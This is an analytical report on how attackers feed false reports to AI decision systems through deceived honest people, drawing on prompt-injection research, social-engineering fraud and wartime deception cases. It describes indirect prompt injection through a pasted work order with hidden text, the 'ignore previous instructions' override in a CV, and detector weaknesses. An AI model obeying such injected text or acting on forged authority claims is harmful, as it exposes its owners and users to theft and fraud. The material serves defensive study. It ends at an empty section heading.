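# False reports fed to AI decision systems through deceived human intermediaries

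## How a person's report reaches an AI decision, and where an adversary can enter

Organisations increasingly let software act on what people tell it. A helpdesk system resets a password because an employee asks, and a bank releases a payment after the customer states what it is for. An adversary may be able to cause a wrong decision by deceiving an honest person whose reports the software accepts, without breaking into the software itself. That person will then file the false report in good faith and under her own name.

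A report here is any statement about the world that a person supplies and an AI system uses as input. The originator is whoever first produced the report's content, and the intermediary is the trusted person who passes it on. The AI decision system at the end of the chain is software that uses machine learning to rank, summarise, recommend or act based on reports.

### The chain, with an example

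In an invented case, the owner of an office building runs an AI agent that handles maintenance and access requests. One afternoon a man telephones the facilities manager, gives the name of the firm that services the lifts, and says that a crew will come at nine that evening to replace a worn brake part and will need the loading bay open until eleven. The firm is not sending anyone, but it does have a contract with the building, and one of the lifts has been noisy all week. The manager files a ticket requesting that the loading bay be open from nine to eleven for an urgent repair by the lift contractor. The agent confirms that she may request out-of-hours access and that the firm is an approved contractor, then schedules the door to unlock.

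The chain has five stages: originator, intermediary, intake, model and decision. The caller is the originator, and the owner's software has no record of him. The manager is the intermediary. Intake covers everything between the person's account and the text that reaches the model, including the form with its fixed fields and perhaps a transcript, a summary, or notes stored from earlier tickets. Information drops out at this stage. The manager knew that a stranger had phoned her, but she wrote in her ticket as fact that a contractor was coming. Software can lose more information. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that automatic summaries and stored notes often keep the claim that an action is authorised but drop the label marking it as unverified, and that AI monitors then approve risky actions more often.

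The model in the example is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. By itself it only produces text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, defines an AI agent as software that can interact with its environment, receive information and take self-directed actions towards a goal someone else has set. In practice, a program prompts the language model repeatedly, carries out the function calls the model writes (such as looking up an account or unlocking a door), and puts the results into the next prompt.

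In this example, the AI system's decision unlocks a door. Other systems may only assign a place in a queue or add a line to a briefing, which gives the person reading it another chance to ask questions.

An adversary could enter at any of these stages, for example by breaking into the ticket system or tampering with the model. In *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*, Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026) name tickets, logs and user requests as entry points to automated network management, where a malicious input could lead an agent to give network capacity to the wrong service. They extrapolate this scenario from attacks shown in other settings. The caller in the example enters earlier, before anything has reached a computer.

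### Who is trusted, and why

The manager's message was a ticket, which is a request or fault report that an employee or customer files in a work-tracking system. She is the account holder, and she is trusted because of her role. The owner hired her, gave her a login and decided what she may ask for. A typical ticket system checks that she is entitled to make the request, but it has no field for how she learned what she is reporting.

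If the form had made her tick a box saying "contractor's identity confirmed", she would have added an attestation. An attestation is a declaration about something such as an identity, a permission or the purpose of a payment, which the system cannot check from the declaration alone. Systems rely on the person making it because she is supposed to know whether it is true, and often because she will be held responsible if it is false. For example, a bank asks the customer what a transfer is for because nobody is better placed to say. That is still the case when a fraudster has deceived her, but she will then sincerely give the wrong answer.

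Spotter messages are observations from people who can see something that the system's owner cannot, such as a volunteer reporting a drone overhead. The receiver trusts spotters because of where they are standing and sometimes because of their training. Their messages tend to be urgent, so there is little time to check them. A tip is information about someone else's conduct, usually from a member of the public and often anonymous, such as a report to the US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tip line. The receiver may have almost no reason to trust the tipster, but it accepts tips from strangers because refusing them would lose the true ones too. Any confidence it has in a tip must come from the tip's detail or its agreement with other evidence. An honest tipster who repeats a rumour that an adversary planted is an intermediary, like the facilities manager.

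### Deceived, complicit or impersonated

The same false ticket could have arrived in other ways. The manager might have knowingly taken part, which would make her a complicit intermediary. The classic example is wartime double agents, who knowingly sent false reports to a service that trusted them. Or someone might have impersonated her by stealing her password and writing the ticket without her knowledge. This report is about honest intermediaries who have been deceived.

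The distinction matters because the usual safeguards address the other two cases. A second login factor can stop a password thief, but in this example the manager herself is logging in. Audits and the threat of dismissal may deter an employee from conspiring, but they do little to deter someone who believes she is doing her job well. Asking her to confirm the request doesn't help either, because she will confirm it. The impersonation happens one stage earlier, when the caller pretends to be from the lift firm over a telephone line that the owner's login system does not cover.

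Company guidance on AI agents usually describes a simpler situation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer while outsiders try to mislead him, for example a customer who falsely claims that a refund never arrived. That system has three actors, and the liar talks directly to the agent. A deceived intermediary adds a fourth actor, so the agent deals only with someone who is telling the truth as she understands it.

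### False facts and hidden instructions

A report can do harm by carrying a false fact or a hidden instruction. The example so far contains only a false fact, that a lift crew is coming. Suppose the caller also emails a work order, and the manager pastes its text into the ticket. The text includes a line, written in white on a white background, telling any AI system to add the caller's phone number to the list of permanent keyholders. If the agent does so, the attack is a prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside material the model was asked to read. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks with support tickets.

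Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they do not inherently distinguish a developer's instructions from outside content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers join the two into a single prompt and the model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruitment tool uses a model to score CVs, and the model may comply when a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

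Standard definitions do not easily classify a prompt injection that an honest person delivers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the attack to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct if it comes through the user's own input, and indirect if it comes through an outside resource that the attacker controls and the model processes. A work order pasted into a ticket is both the user's input and a third party's content. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, lists this in its vulnerability database as a "user-mediated attack". According to the entry, when a well-meaning user forwards untrusted material, the agent treats it as a high-priority directive from the user and fails to verify it.

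False facts have had less attention. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) contrasts two messages that a website might leave for an agent shopping for flights. Both offer tickets for £100. The first also tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an instruction. The second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, which is only information. The agent should probably buy if the promise is true, but if it is a lie, the agent loses its user's money while doing the job it was given.

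A hidden instruction changes the system's goal, whereas a false fact misleads a system that is working as designed, so a model that never followed instructions buried in its data would still open the loading bay for the lift crew.

Real attacks often combine instructions with false claims. OpenAI reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that gave the assistant steps to follow and falsely stated that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked half the time. Some instructions also fit the task so well that they are hard to notice. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an invoice containing an instruction to pay it, as invoices usually do.

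### Why filters miss a false fact

A common defence is a filter, or detector, that examines incoming text and blocks anything resembling an attack. A filter that receives only the text cannot distinguish a false report from a true one with the same wording. The ticket about the lift crew would read the same, word for word, if the crew were real, so the filter must give both tickets the same score and either pass both or block both. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for filters placed between an agent and the outside world, saying that detecting a well-developed attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

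Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether filters could pick out claims of authority in emails. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause asserted some authority, for instance that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply; in the other, it was neutral. They then ran two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all the emails. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Telling true claims from false ones is harder, because the two may be worded identically.

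Filters perform poorly even on the instructions they are meant to catch. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that detectors at their default settings raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless outputs from an agent's tools. When the threshold was set to hold false alarms to 1%, the detectors missed almost every injected output. One of them, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection at that same false-alarm rate on a different benchmark, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another. Better training could plausibly improve these numbers, but it could not help a text-only filter with the lift ticket.

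Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn the point into a general argument about agents. They consider two states of the world that look identical to the agent after every available check. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has made up the claim that seems to justify it. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then wrongly acts on the false report with probability *p* (false acceptance) and wrongly refuses the true one with probability 1 − *p* (false rejection). These probabilities add up to one, so making the agent more suspicious reduces false acceptances only by increasing false rejections by the same amount.

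The argument depends on the two states being indistinguishable to the agent, and the paper acknowledges that its proof does not show that such pairs always exist. Whether the agent can tell the states apart depends on what evidence it can check outside the report. If it could call the lift firm on the number in the maintenance contract, for example, it could distinguish the two evenings.

Without such evidence, models have tended to accept what they read. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 made-up scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked each model whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included 88.6% of the documents on average, ranging from 61.7% to 98.3%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results also may not carry over to more consequential actions, such as unlocking a door.

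### Neighbouring attacks

Two better-known attacks on machine learning also use false input. In data poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, an adversary controls part of the data from which a model learns. This damages the model itself, which may later make errors even on truthful reports. Attacks on sensors use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output. The standard example is an altered stop sign that a car's vision system classifies as a speed limit sign.

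One way to tell a false report apart from both is to ask what a competent person would have done in the system's place. A human driver would still have seen a stop sign, but a human clerk with the facilities manager's ticket and the same list of approved contractors would most likely have opened the loading bay. The categories can overlap, since an organisation may train next year's model on its old reports, and a false ticket then becomes poisoned data as well.

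### What the adversary needs and what it gains

OpenAI borrows a scheme from conventional security in which an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The caller's source is the manager, whom he can reach with just a telephone number. The sink is the agent's control of the door. To connect the two, he must know what triggers action: that the manager can request access, that lift repairs count as urgent, and which firm holds the contract, though some of this is probably on a sticker inside the lift.

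In return, the caller gets the manager's standing. David C's article passes on a sensible design rule for agents, that a language model handling information from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The rule would have stopped the caller if he had written to the agent himself. But once the manager has filed the ticket, she is the party on record, so the rule lets the agent act on his report with her privileges. A further experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gives some idea of how useful this standing is to an attacker. An attacking model, allowed many attempts, wrote emails to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not been refined, and its most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. Someone who deceives the user doesn't need to invent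 such a message, because the user sends a real one.

The caller is also harder to connect to the theft. The logs record an authorised employee making an ordinary request, so she will be questioned first when the theft is discovered. David C advises defenders to watch for an agent's failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries, but a caller who practises on receptionists leaves no such failures in the logs.

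An adversary who relies on a deceived person to pass on a false report has less control over it. The manager may put the story in her own words and leave out the detail that mattered, or file the ticket a day late. She may also find it odd that the usual technician did not ring, and phone the lift firm to ask.

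## What intelligence history shows about planting reports

Like an adversary trying to deceive an AI system, intelligence services have long had to get false reports to an enemy through people the enemy trusted. Two cases are well documented. During the Second World War, British intelligence sent Germany invented reports through a double agent, Juan Pujol. Some sixty years later, an Iraqi asylum seeker described mobile germ-weapon factories that did not exist, and the United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq.

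Both men knew they were lying, so the honest intermediaries were the officials who passed on their reports. Pujol's German controllers in Madrid relayed his messages to Berlin, and a US military intelligence service circulated the Iraqi's claims in Washington. These officials were in the same position as the facilities manager with her ticket about the lift crew.

### Garbo and his invented sub-agents

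Pujol, whom the British codenamed Garbo, began deceiving the Germans on his own. According to MI5's own account, *Agent GARBO*, he approached British officials three times in 1941 without success. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi Spanish official about to travel to London, where he would recruit spies for them. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his "London" reports using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines. He had never been to Britain, and he made mistakes, such as telling his controller that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Germans seem not to have noticed. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 39 invented reports over nine months. British codebreakers learned from intercepted signals that German submarines were preparing to attack a convoy Pujol had invented in one of these reports.

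MI5 took over Pujol's case when he reached London in April 1942 and paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two men had invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet US army sergeant. The sub-agents explained how Pujol could know what was happening in ports and camps he could not visit. Tavares explains that if the Germans found a report was false, Pujol could blame a sub-agent and disown him, which protected the rest of the network. When a sub-agent became a liability, the two men would invent a terminal illness for him or pretend that MI5 had discovered and arrested him.

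All the reports came from one office, though Berlin believed that a man in London was gathering them from people all over Britain and sending them to a man in Spain, who passed them on. Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. The official history of British intelligence, which MI5 cites, concluded that this material so flooded the Germans, in Spain at least, that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. That meant they had stopped looking for a source that the British did not control.

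### True reports that came too late

People soon stop listening to a source who is always wrong, so MI5 also had to send true reports, and it chose ones that Germany could no longer use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the invented agents reported in a letter that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but the British timed it to arrive too late to warn the Germans. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent".

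The British repeated the trick on D-Day, with much more at risk. The Twenty Committee, which coordinated the double agents, persuaded the Supreme Commander to let Pujol reveal the invasion of Normandy a few hours before it began. Pujol told the Germans in Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June. In MI5's account, the German radio operator missed the appointment. In Tavares's, the Germans received the message but did not decode and forward it until 6.08, after the bombardment had started. Either way, Pujol appeared to have tried to warn them, and he sent an angry complaint about their negligence.

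The Germans judged Pujol by whether his reports turned out to be accurate. They do not appear to have asked whether any of the accurate ones had helped them. An adversary can earn that kind of trust while giving up little, by reporting facts the victim is about to learn anyway.

### The message after D-Day, and how much it moved

The British had built up this credibility for Operation Fortitude, the plan to mislead Germany about where the invasion would come. Its southern half was meant to convince the German high command that the main landing would be in the Pas de Calais, north-east of Normandy, and that any landing in Normandy was a diversion. The plan relied on a largely fictitious army group in Kent and Essex under General George Patton, whose eleven non-existent divisions supposedly held 150,000 men. Between January 1944 and D-Day, Pujol and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages,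 many of which added small details to this picture. Other double agents backed up his reports. In late April, for example, Pujol reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, and a few days later Brutus, a Polish officer who also worked for the British, reported the same thing. Both divisions were still in the west of the country. By May the Germans put Allied strength in Britain at 79 divisions, when the true number was 52.

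Just before midnight on 8 June (MI5 dates the message to the 9th), Pujol reported that he had consulted his agents. He said that, with troops still massed in the south-east, he believed the Normandy landings were a diversion to draw off German reserves and that the next attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais. Tavares traces the message from Madrid to Berlin and on to Hitler, who had a copy by ten in the evening of 9 June. By 7.30 the next morning Hitler had cancelled orders moving forces towards Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. According to MI5, German commanders kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to send divisions from there to Normandy. *Fortitude South*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, adds that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports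 when describing his meetings with the head of the high command.

This is good evidence that the message reached the top and that the people there took it seriously. It is less clear whether it changed their decision. Tavares notes that an agent in Stockholm whom MI5 did not control had independently come to the same conclusion, and that a second German agent there was predicting landings in Norway and Denmark. Hitler therefore had several reports pointing to further attacks when he halted the division, and he had already been expecting a landing in the Pas de Calais. According to HistoryNet, the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German 15th Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, even if Berlin had ordered it to. In her view, Pujol at best reinforced what the Germans already believed.

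Fortitude's northern half, which feigned a threat to Norway, shows why the outcome alone is weak evidence that a deception worked. The British broadcast false radio traffic from Scotland for German listening units in Norway to pick up, but the Germans had moved those units to Finland to work against the Russians. The German garrison stayed in Norway anyway. If the listening units had still been there, the broadcasts would probably have received some of the credit.

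Barbier's argument seems strong against the popular claim that one man's message saved the landings, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that the message had some effect. Hitler ordered a division to move, then stopped it within hours of reading a report that gave him a reason to, so the message plausibly contributed to at least that delay. The Germans' much longer wait in the Pas de Calais probably owed more to the inflated count of Allied divisions, which Pujol, Brutus and the false radio traffic had built up over months, and to what they already believed before the deception began.

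### Curveball: a report that nobody validated

No intelligence service wrote the material supplied by the Iraqi, a chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, but his case shows how a source's reports can affect the agencies that receive them. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, where earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. A presidential commission that investigated the case in detail found that this change rested largely on Curveball's claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants.

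He had first told his story to a foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies as Germany's. That service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access, saying he would refuse to speak to them. It passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from him.

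Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether the source was truthful. One of its officials told the commission that it considered itself only a "conduit", that validating a source was the analysts' job, and that a source was validated if they found his information credible. The analysts found his reports detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already knew. But as the commission points out, an analyst can establish only that an account is internally consistent and fits the access the source claims to have. Someone else has to confirm that he had that access, look into his motives and check that no hostile service controls him. Defense HUMINT and the analysts each left these checks to the other or to the Germans.

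There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. The only American who met him before the war, in May 2000, noticed that he appeared to have a hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and could not locate him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. The most concrete warning came from satellite images of the site where he placed the mobile plants, which showed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

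Once analysts had accepted that explanation, it is hard to see what image could have counted against the story. They also took the failure to find any mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. The commission traces this habit to 1991, when the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and resolved not to be fooled again. A CIA review of the Iraq intelligence likewise found that untested, long-held assumptions had strongly influenced the analysis.

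The October 2002 estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had reported something similar, with one report each. One of them took his statement back in October 2003. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 declaring another a fabricator, but it never recalled his report or attached the notice to it, and analysts were using the report again by July. Anyone reading the estimate would have thought the claim had much broader support than it did. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought it meant that he was reliable.

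In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the German service. As the division chief recalled it, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", since he assumed that other sources supported the case. In December one of his subordinates argued with the lead analyst over whether to rely on Curveball at all, and the analyst won. The division chief describes later conversations with senior officials that they do not remember. The commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it went up the chain. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims before the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

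The CIA took more than a year to admit the error. After the invasion, analysts in Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. Two CIA analysts who questioned his reliability lost their positions for "causing waves", according to a passage in the commission's chapter on Iraq that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted. The CIA interviewed Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency recalled all his reports.

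The CIA's best guess is that he lied to get permanent asylum. Its investigators found no evidence that any organisation had directed him, including the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that some suspected. He was a fabricator rather than an enemy plant. The case is therefore limited as evidence about adversaries, because nobody was adjusting his story to suit the audience or studying how it was received. It still suggests that an adversary might need to do little of either when the receiver wants the report to be true and nobody is responsible for checking the source.

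### The maxims and the data behind them

The CIA's April 1980 research paper *Deception Maxims* collected rules of thumb about deception and compared some of them with the historical record. One is that it is easier to keep an enemy believing what he already believes than to change his mind. Fortitude applied this rule by making the main attack appear to be coming where Hitler expected it.

Another maxim, Jones's lemma, is named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist in wartime intelligence. It holds that deception becomes harder as the victim has more channels of information, but that, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe him. The deceiver's success therefore depends on whether any channel remains outside his control. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who described the double agents' work, wrote that "we actively ran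 and controlled the German espionage system in this country", a line that MI5 quotes in its wartime history. The Luftwaffe could have checked some of the reports from the air, but Allied fighters kept most of its reconnaissance aircraft away. Satellite images, which Curveball did not control, conflicted with his story, but the story survived because the analysts explained the conflict away.

A deceiver also needs feedback on what the victim believes. The British had unusually good feedback because they were reading encrypted German radio traffic, often as quickly as its intended recipients. The Twenty Committee could therefore drop stories the Germans doubted and build on those they accepted. The Germans also revealed what they already knew and what worried them in the questionnaires they sent their agents.

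The paper's data cover 232 military engagements from 1914 to 1973. When a deception fitted what the victim already believed, the attacker achieved surprise in 106 of 110 cases, or 96%. When it did not fit, the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of 21, or 81%. The difference is consistent with the maxim, but it depends on eight failures, four in each group. If two of the failures in the smaller group had succeeded, its rate would have been 90%. Even deceptions that went against the victim's beliefs mostly succeeded.

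The paper also covers false alarms, which can wear down a victim's response until he ignores the real attack. The attacker achieved surprise in all 23 engagements that combined false alarms with deception. This is weak evidence that the false alarms helped, because surprise followed in about 94% of the 131 deception cases above. At that rate, 23 in a row would occur about one time in four even if false alarms added nothing.

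Using these figures here raises larger problems. The engagements are a convenience sample, chosen because they were available rather than drawn at random. Successful deceptions probably leave more of a record than attempts the victim never noticed, so the success rates are likely too high. The data also cover every kind of deception, including dummy equipment and false radio traffic as well as human reports. They measure whether the attacker achieved surprise, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the deception. They give some support to the maxim about preconceptions, but no estimate of how often a planted report will fool a person, let alone a program.

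### When to spend a trusted source

A deceiver who has built up a trusted source must decide when to use it, since a large lie may well expose it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) modeled this choice in *The rational timing of surprise*, and *Deception Maxims* adopts his model. Opportunities with different stakes arise one after another, and each time the deceiver can use the source or save it for something more important. Waiting costs money and risks losing the source. The best policy in the model is to use the source the first time the stakes reach a certain threshold. That threshold should be higher when high-stakes opportunities are common, and lower when the source is expensive to maintain or likely to be discovered.

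A game with one die shows the trade-off. Each roll costs $3.50, and after any roll the player may stop and collect $3 for every spot showing. A player who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because a six pays $18 but takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21. So it is better to wait for high stakes, but not for the highest. In a real conflict, the stakes at one point often affect the odds of what comes next, so a fixed threshold may not be the best rule.

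MI5 behaved much as the model recommends. Tavares describes a policy of building up the most trusted agents over years and holding them ready for one large deception at a critical moment. A long record of accurate reports therefore cannot prove to the victim that a source is honest, because a patient deceiver would build the same record and exploit it when the stakes are highest. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents at that point.

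### Which lessons carry over to software

Some of these lessons, such as Jones's lemma, concern how information moves and should apply to any receiver, human or not. If an AI decision system counts five reports that share an originator as five separate pieces of evidence, it will make the mistake that Berlin made about Pujol and Brutus. Software could make this mistake easier to exploit. MI5 had to work hard to keep the stories of 27 invented people consistent, whereas current language models can write that much plausible correspondence quickly and cheaply.

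Automated systems are likely to have the same gap that let Curveball through. In the lift crew example, the software checks only the manager, who, like Defense HUMINT, may think she is only passing something on. Automatic summaries can also lose caveats, as Hu found, much as caveats were lost on the way to Powell. An agent that keeps notes from old tickets can go on using a report after someone has found it to be false, as the analysts did in July 2002.

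True but late reports could deceive any system that trusts a source more each time a report proves correct. In the month before the false report, the caller could phone the manager twice about real maintenance visits that the lift firm had already announced. The manager's two tickets would be accurate, and both she and the software would have more reason to trust the third report. A system could resist this by giving credit only for information it could not already have obtained elsewhere, but then honest people who report ordinary things would not get credit either.

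The maxim on false alarms depends more on human psychology. A guard who has answered ten false alarms is tired and annoyed by the eleventh, but a language model that processes each ticket separately is unaffected by the earlier ones. The effect can still arise if the owner raises the alarm threshold after too many wasted call-outs, or trains the next version of the system on records that mark such alarms as false. An adversary could exploit either change, but he would be influencing the people who maintain the system, and it would take weeks or months.

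The lesson about preconceptions applies only partly to software. Software has something like preconceptions in its training and in the records it consults, and the lift story is helped by fitting those records. Favouring reports that fit is often correct, since true reports tend to fit too. Analysts went wrong with Curveball in 2002 by explaining away evidence against a theory they had committed themselves to, and managers then worried about how a retreat would look. A program has no career to protect, although its owner may. Only experiments on language models can show whether they also explain away contrary evidence.

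An adversary can get feedback about software more easily than about people. If he knows which model the building's owner uses, he may be able to rehearse on a copy, and if the attack works he will see the loading bay open. He cannot rehearse on the manager. MI5 could read Madrid's messages to Berlin and adjust the next letter, but someone who calls the manager can judge her reaction only by her tone of voice and cannot know what she will write in the ticket.

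Axelrod's model needs one change when the intermediary is honest, because the deceiver does not have to build or maintain the trust he uses. Pujol and Harris spent two years earning the trust that they used in June 1944, and maintaining it took considerable resources. The manager has earned hers by doing her job, so the caller needs only to telephone her to use it. He can probably do this only once, because after a theft her employer will ask her who called. He therefore has a reason to pass over small requests and save the call for a night when there is something valuable in the loading bay.

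## How honest employees and customers are led to vouch for false facts

Like the caller in the lift example, criminals who target companies and bank customers use the trust that someone else already has, sometimes in a single phone call. This is called social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving an attacker access, information or help. Common targets include help-desk staff, who can reset a colleague's login, and bank customers, who may have to explain an unusual payment before the bank will release it.

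### A help-desk call, step by step

In December 2025 an attacker diverted a physician's salary into another bank account. Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay* summarises an investigation by the security firm Binary Defense. The attacker had a stolen login for a shared mailbox at a healthcare facility, probably from an earlier breach, and used it to choose a target. The attacker then phoned the help desk, posing as the physician, and claimed to be locked out with patients waiting. Staff reset the password and the second login factor. The attacker then logged in and redirected the pay.

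An attacker who can read a shared mailbox can probably see who works where and how colleagues talk to each other, but he can learn a lot without one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anatomy of a Service Desk Social Engineering Attack* gives an invented timeline in which the attacker spends the morning collecting employees' names from LinkedIn and passwords from old leaks. At 14:47 he phones the help desk from what looks like an internal extension, claiming to be Mark from the Denver office, who is locked out before a board presentation. The help desk asks for his employee number. He gives the right one, which he found during his research, and has a new password by 14:51.

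The story about the locked-out doctor is the pretext, a false account that makes the request look ordinary. Doctors do get locked out, and help desks exist partly to let them back in. The waiting patients add urgency and make refusal seem like the worse mistake to the person answering the phone, because turning away a real doctor could hurt someone within the hour, whereas resetting a password is a quick, routine task. The caller also seemed to have a physician's authority. The UK consumer group Which? found in its research on scam victims that deferring to authority and liking people who seem friendly or similar to oneself made it harder to question what a scammer said.

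The attacker, impersonating the physician, made a small request that the help-desk employee had the power to grant. By resetting the login, the employee, an honest intermediary, vouched for the attacker's identity, because every other system treats whoever uses that login as the physician. The payroll software had no access to the phone call. It received a login with a valid password and second factor, followed by a change of bank details, just as it would have if the physician had switched banks. The second factor gave no protection because the staff had replaced it at the attacker's request. Calling the physician back on a number already on file would probably have ended the attack.

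Okta, which sells login software, describes the same sequence at other organisations in *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*. It adds that after the reset, the attackers registered their own authenticator, the app or device that supplies the second factor, so they could keep getting in. Okta tracks this activity as a single cluster, according to *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* (Prince, 2025). Incident reports show that the method works, but they can't show how often help desks turn such callers away.

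Attackers can also deceive employees directly, without going through the help desk. On 22 August 2026, someone phoned several employees of the security company ReliaQuest, posing each time as a named member of its security team, and tried to steer them to a fake login page. One employee entered a password and then approved the login notification, which falsely confirmed to the real login system that the employee was the person logging in. ReliaQuest says the attack only temporarily exposed that one identity. But the caller could try several employees and needed to deceive only one.

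An AI agent that took over the help desk's work might have to deal with such callers itself. If it only handles later steps, such as payroll changes, the employee has already decided who the caller is before anything reaches the agent.

### Customers who give the fraudster's answers

Fraudsters get bank customers to vouch for payments in a similar way. UK banks call it authorised push payment fraud when a criminal tricks a customer into sending money herself, rather than stealing her login to send it. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade association, counts 248,070 such cases in 2025. They cost £576.4 million, or about £2,300 each.

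Suppose a bank's fraud model flags one of these payments as unusual, and the app asks the customer what it is for. The model has the amount, the receiving account and her past payments, but not the conversation in which someone persuaded her to pay. Her answer is supposed to supply that missing context. If the fraudster has told her to choose "home improvements", the bank gets an ordinary reason from the account holder herself and may approve the payment.

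*Would I lie to you?* (2026), from the Australian bank ANZ, uses the term "scam-coaching" for criminals preparing victims over days or weeks with scripts, cover stories and instructions for answering bank staff. The consumer group Which? says the two main tactics scammers use to get paid are creating urgency and coaching victims past their bank's warnings.

The facilities manager believes every word of her ticket, but a coached customer may know that "home improvements" is untrue. She says it anyway because she trusts the fraudster, believes in the payment and wants it to go through. Since her story is invented, the bank has a slightly better chance of exposing it with a follow-up question. It lacks that advantage with victims who honestly describe their payment as an investment, because they will answer the follow-up question honestly too.

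The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK banks, has looked at how often victims mislead their bank. FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) reviews 60 confirmed frauds at six firms in which the criminal had convinced the victim that they were in a relationship. In 42% of the cases victims gave misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence, and one of them produced fabricated documents. Another made 15 international payments at a branch, worth £190,000 in total, and said that they were for a property in her country of origin. The staff did not ask for paperwork or query why the money was going to accounts in different names. (The review does not give this victim's sex.)

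The sample contains only frauds that succeeded, so it leaves out customers whose cover story failed in time to stop the payment. It can't show how often coached customers get past a bank's checks, or how common misleading answers are among payments in general.

Staff sometimes missed the fraud even when victims told the truth. One victim explained that a partner in the military could accept only cryptocurrency, sent to Iraq. Staff had screenshots of the conversations, but they missed the fraud in four separate interventions and approved the payment. Another firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts and got poor outcomes in nearly all the cases reviewed. A fraudster can coach a victim for fixed questions more easily than for a real conversation, and an AI system that always asks the same question would probably have the same weakness.

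A payment that gets through can also make the next one easier. The FCA notes that once a firm treats a payee as trusted, it is less likely to flag further payments to that payee, and that romance fraudsters often start with small amounts. UK Finance counts 9.7 payments per romance scam on average. The early payments give the fraudster a track record, much as accurate tickets about routine lift maintenance would give the caller one.

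### Why the stated purpose matters more than it used to

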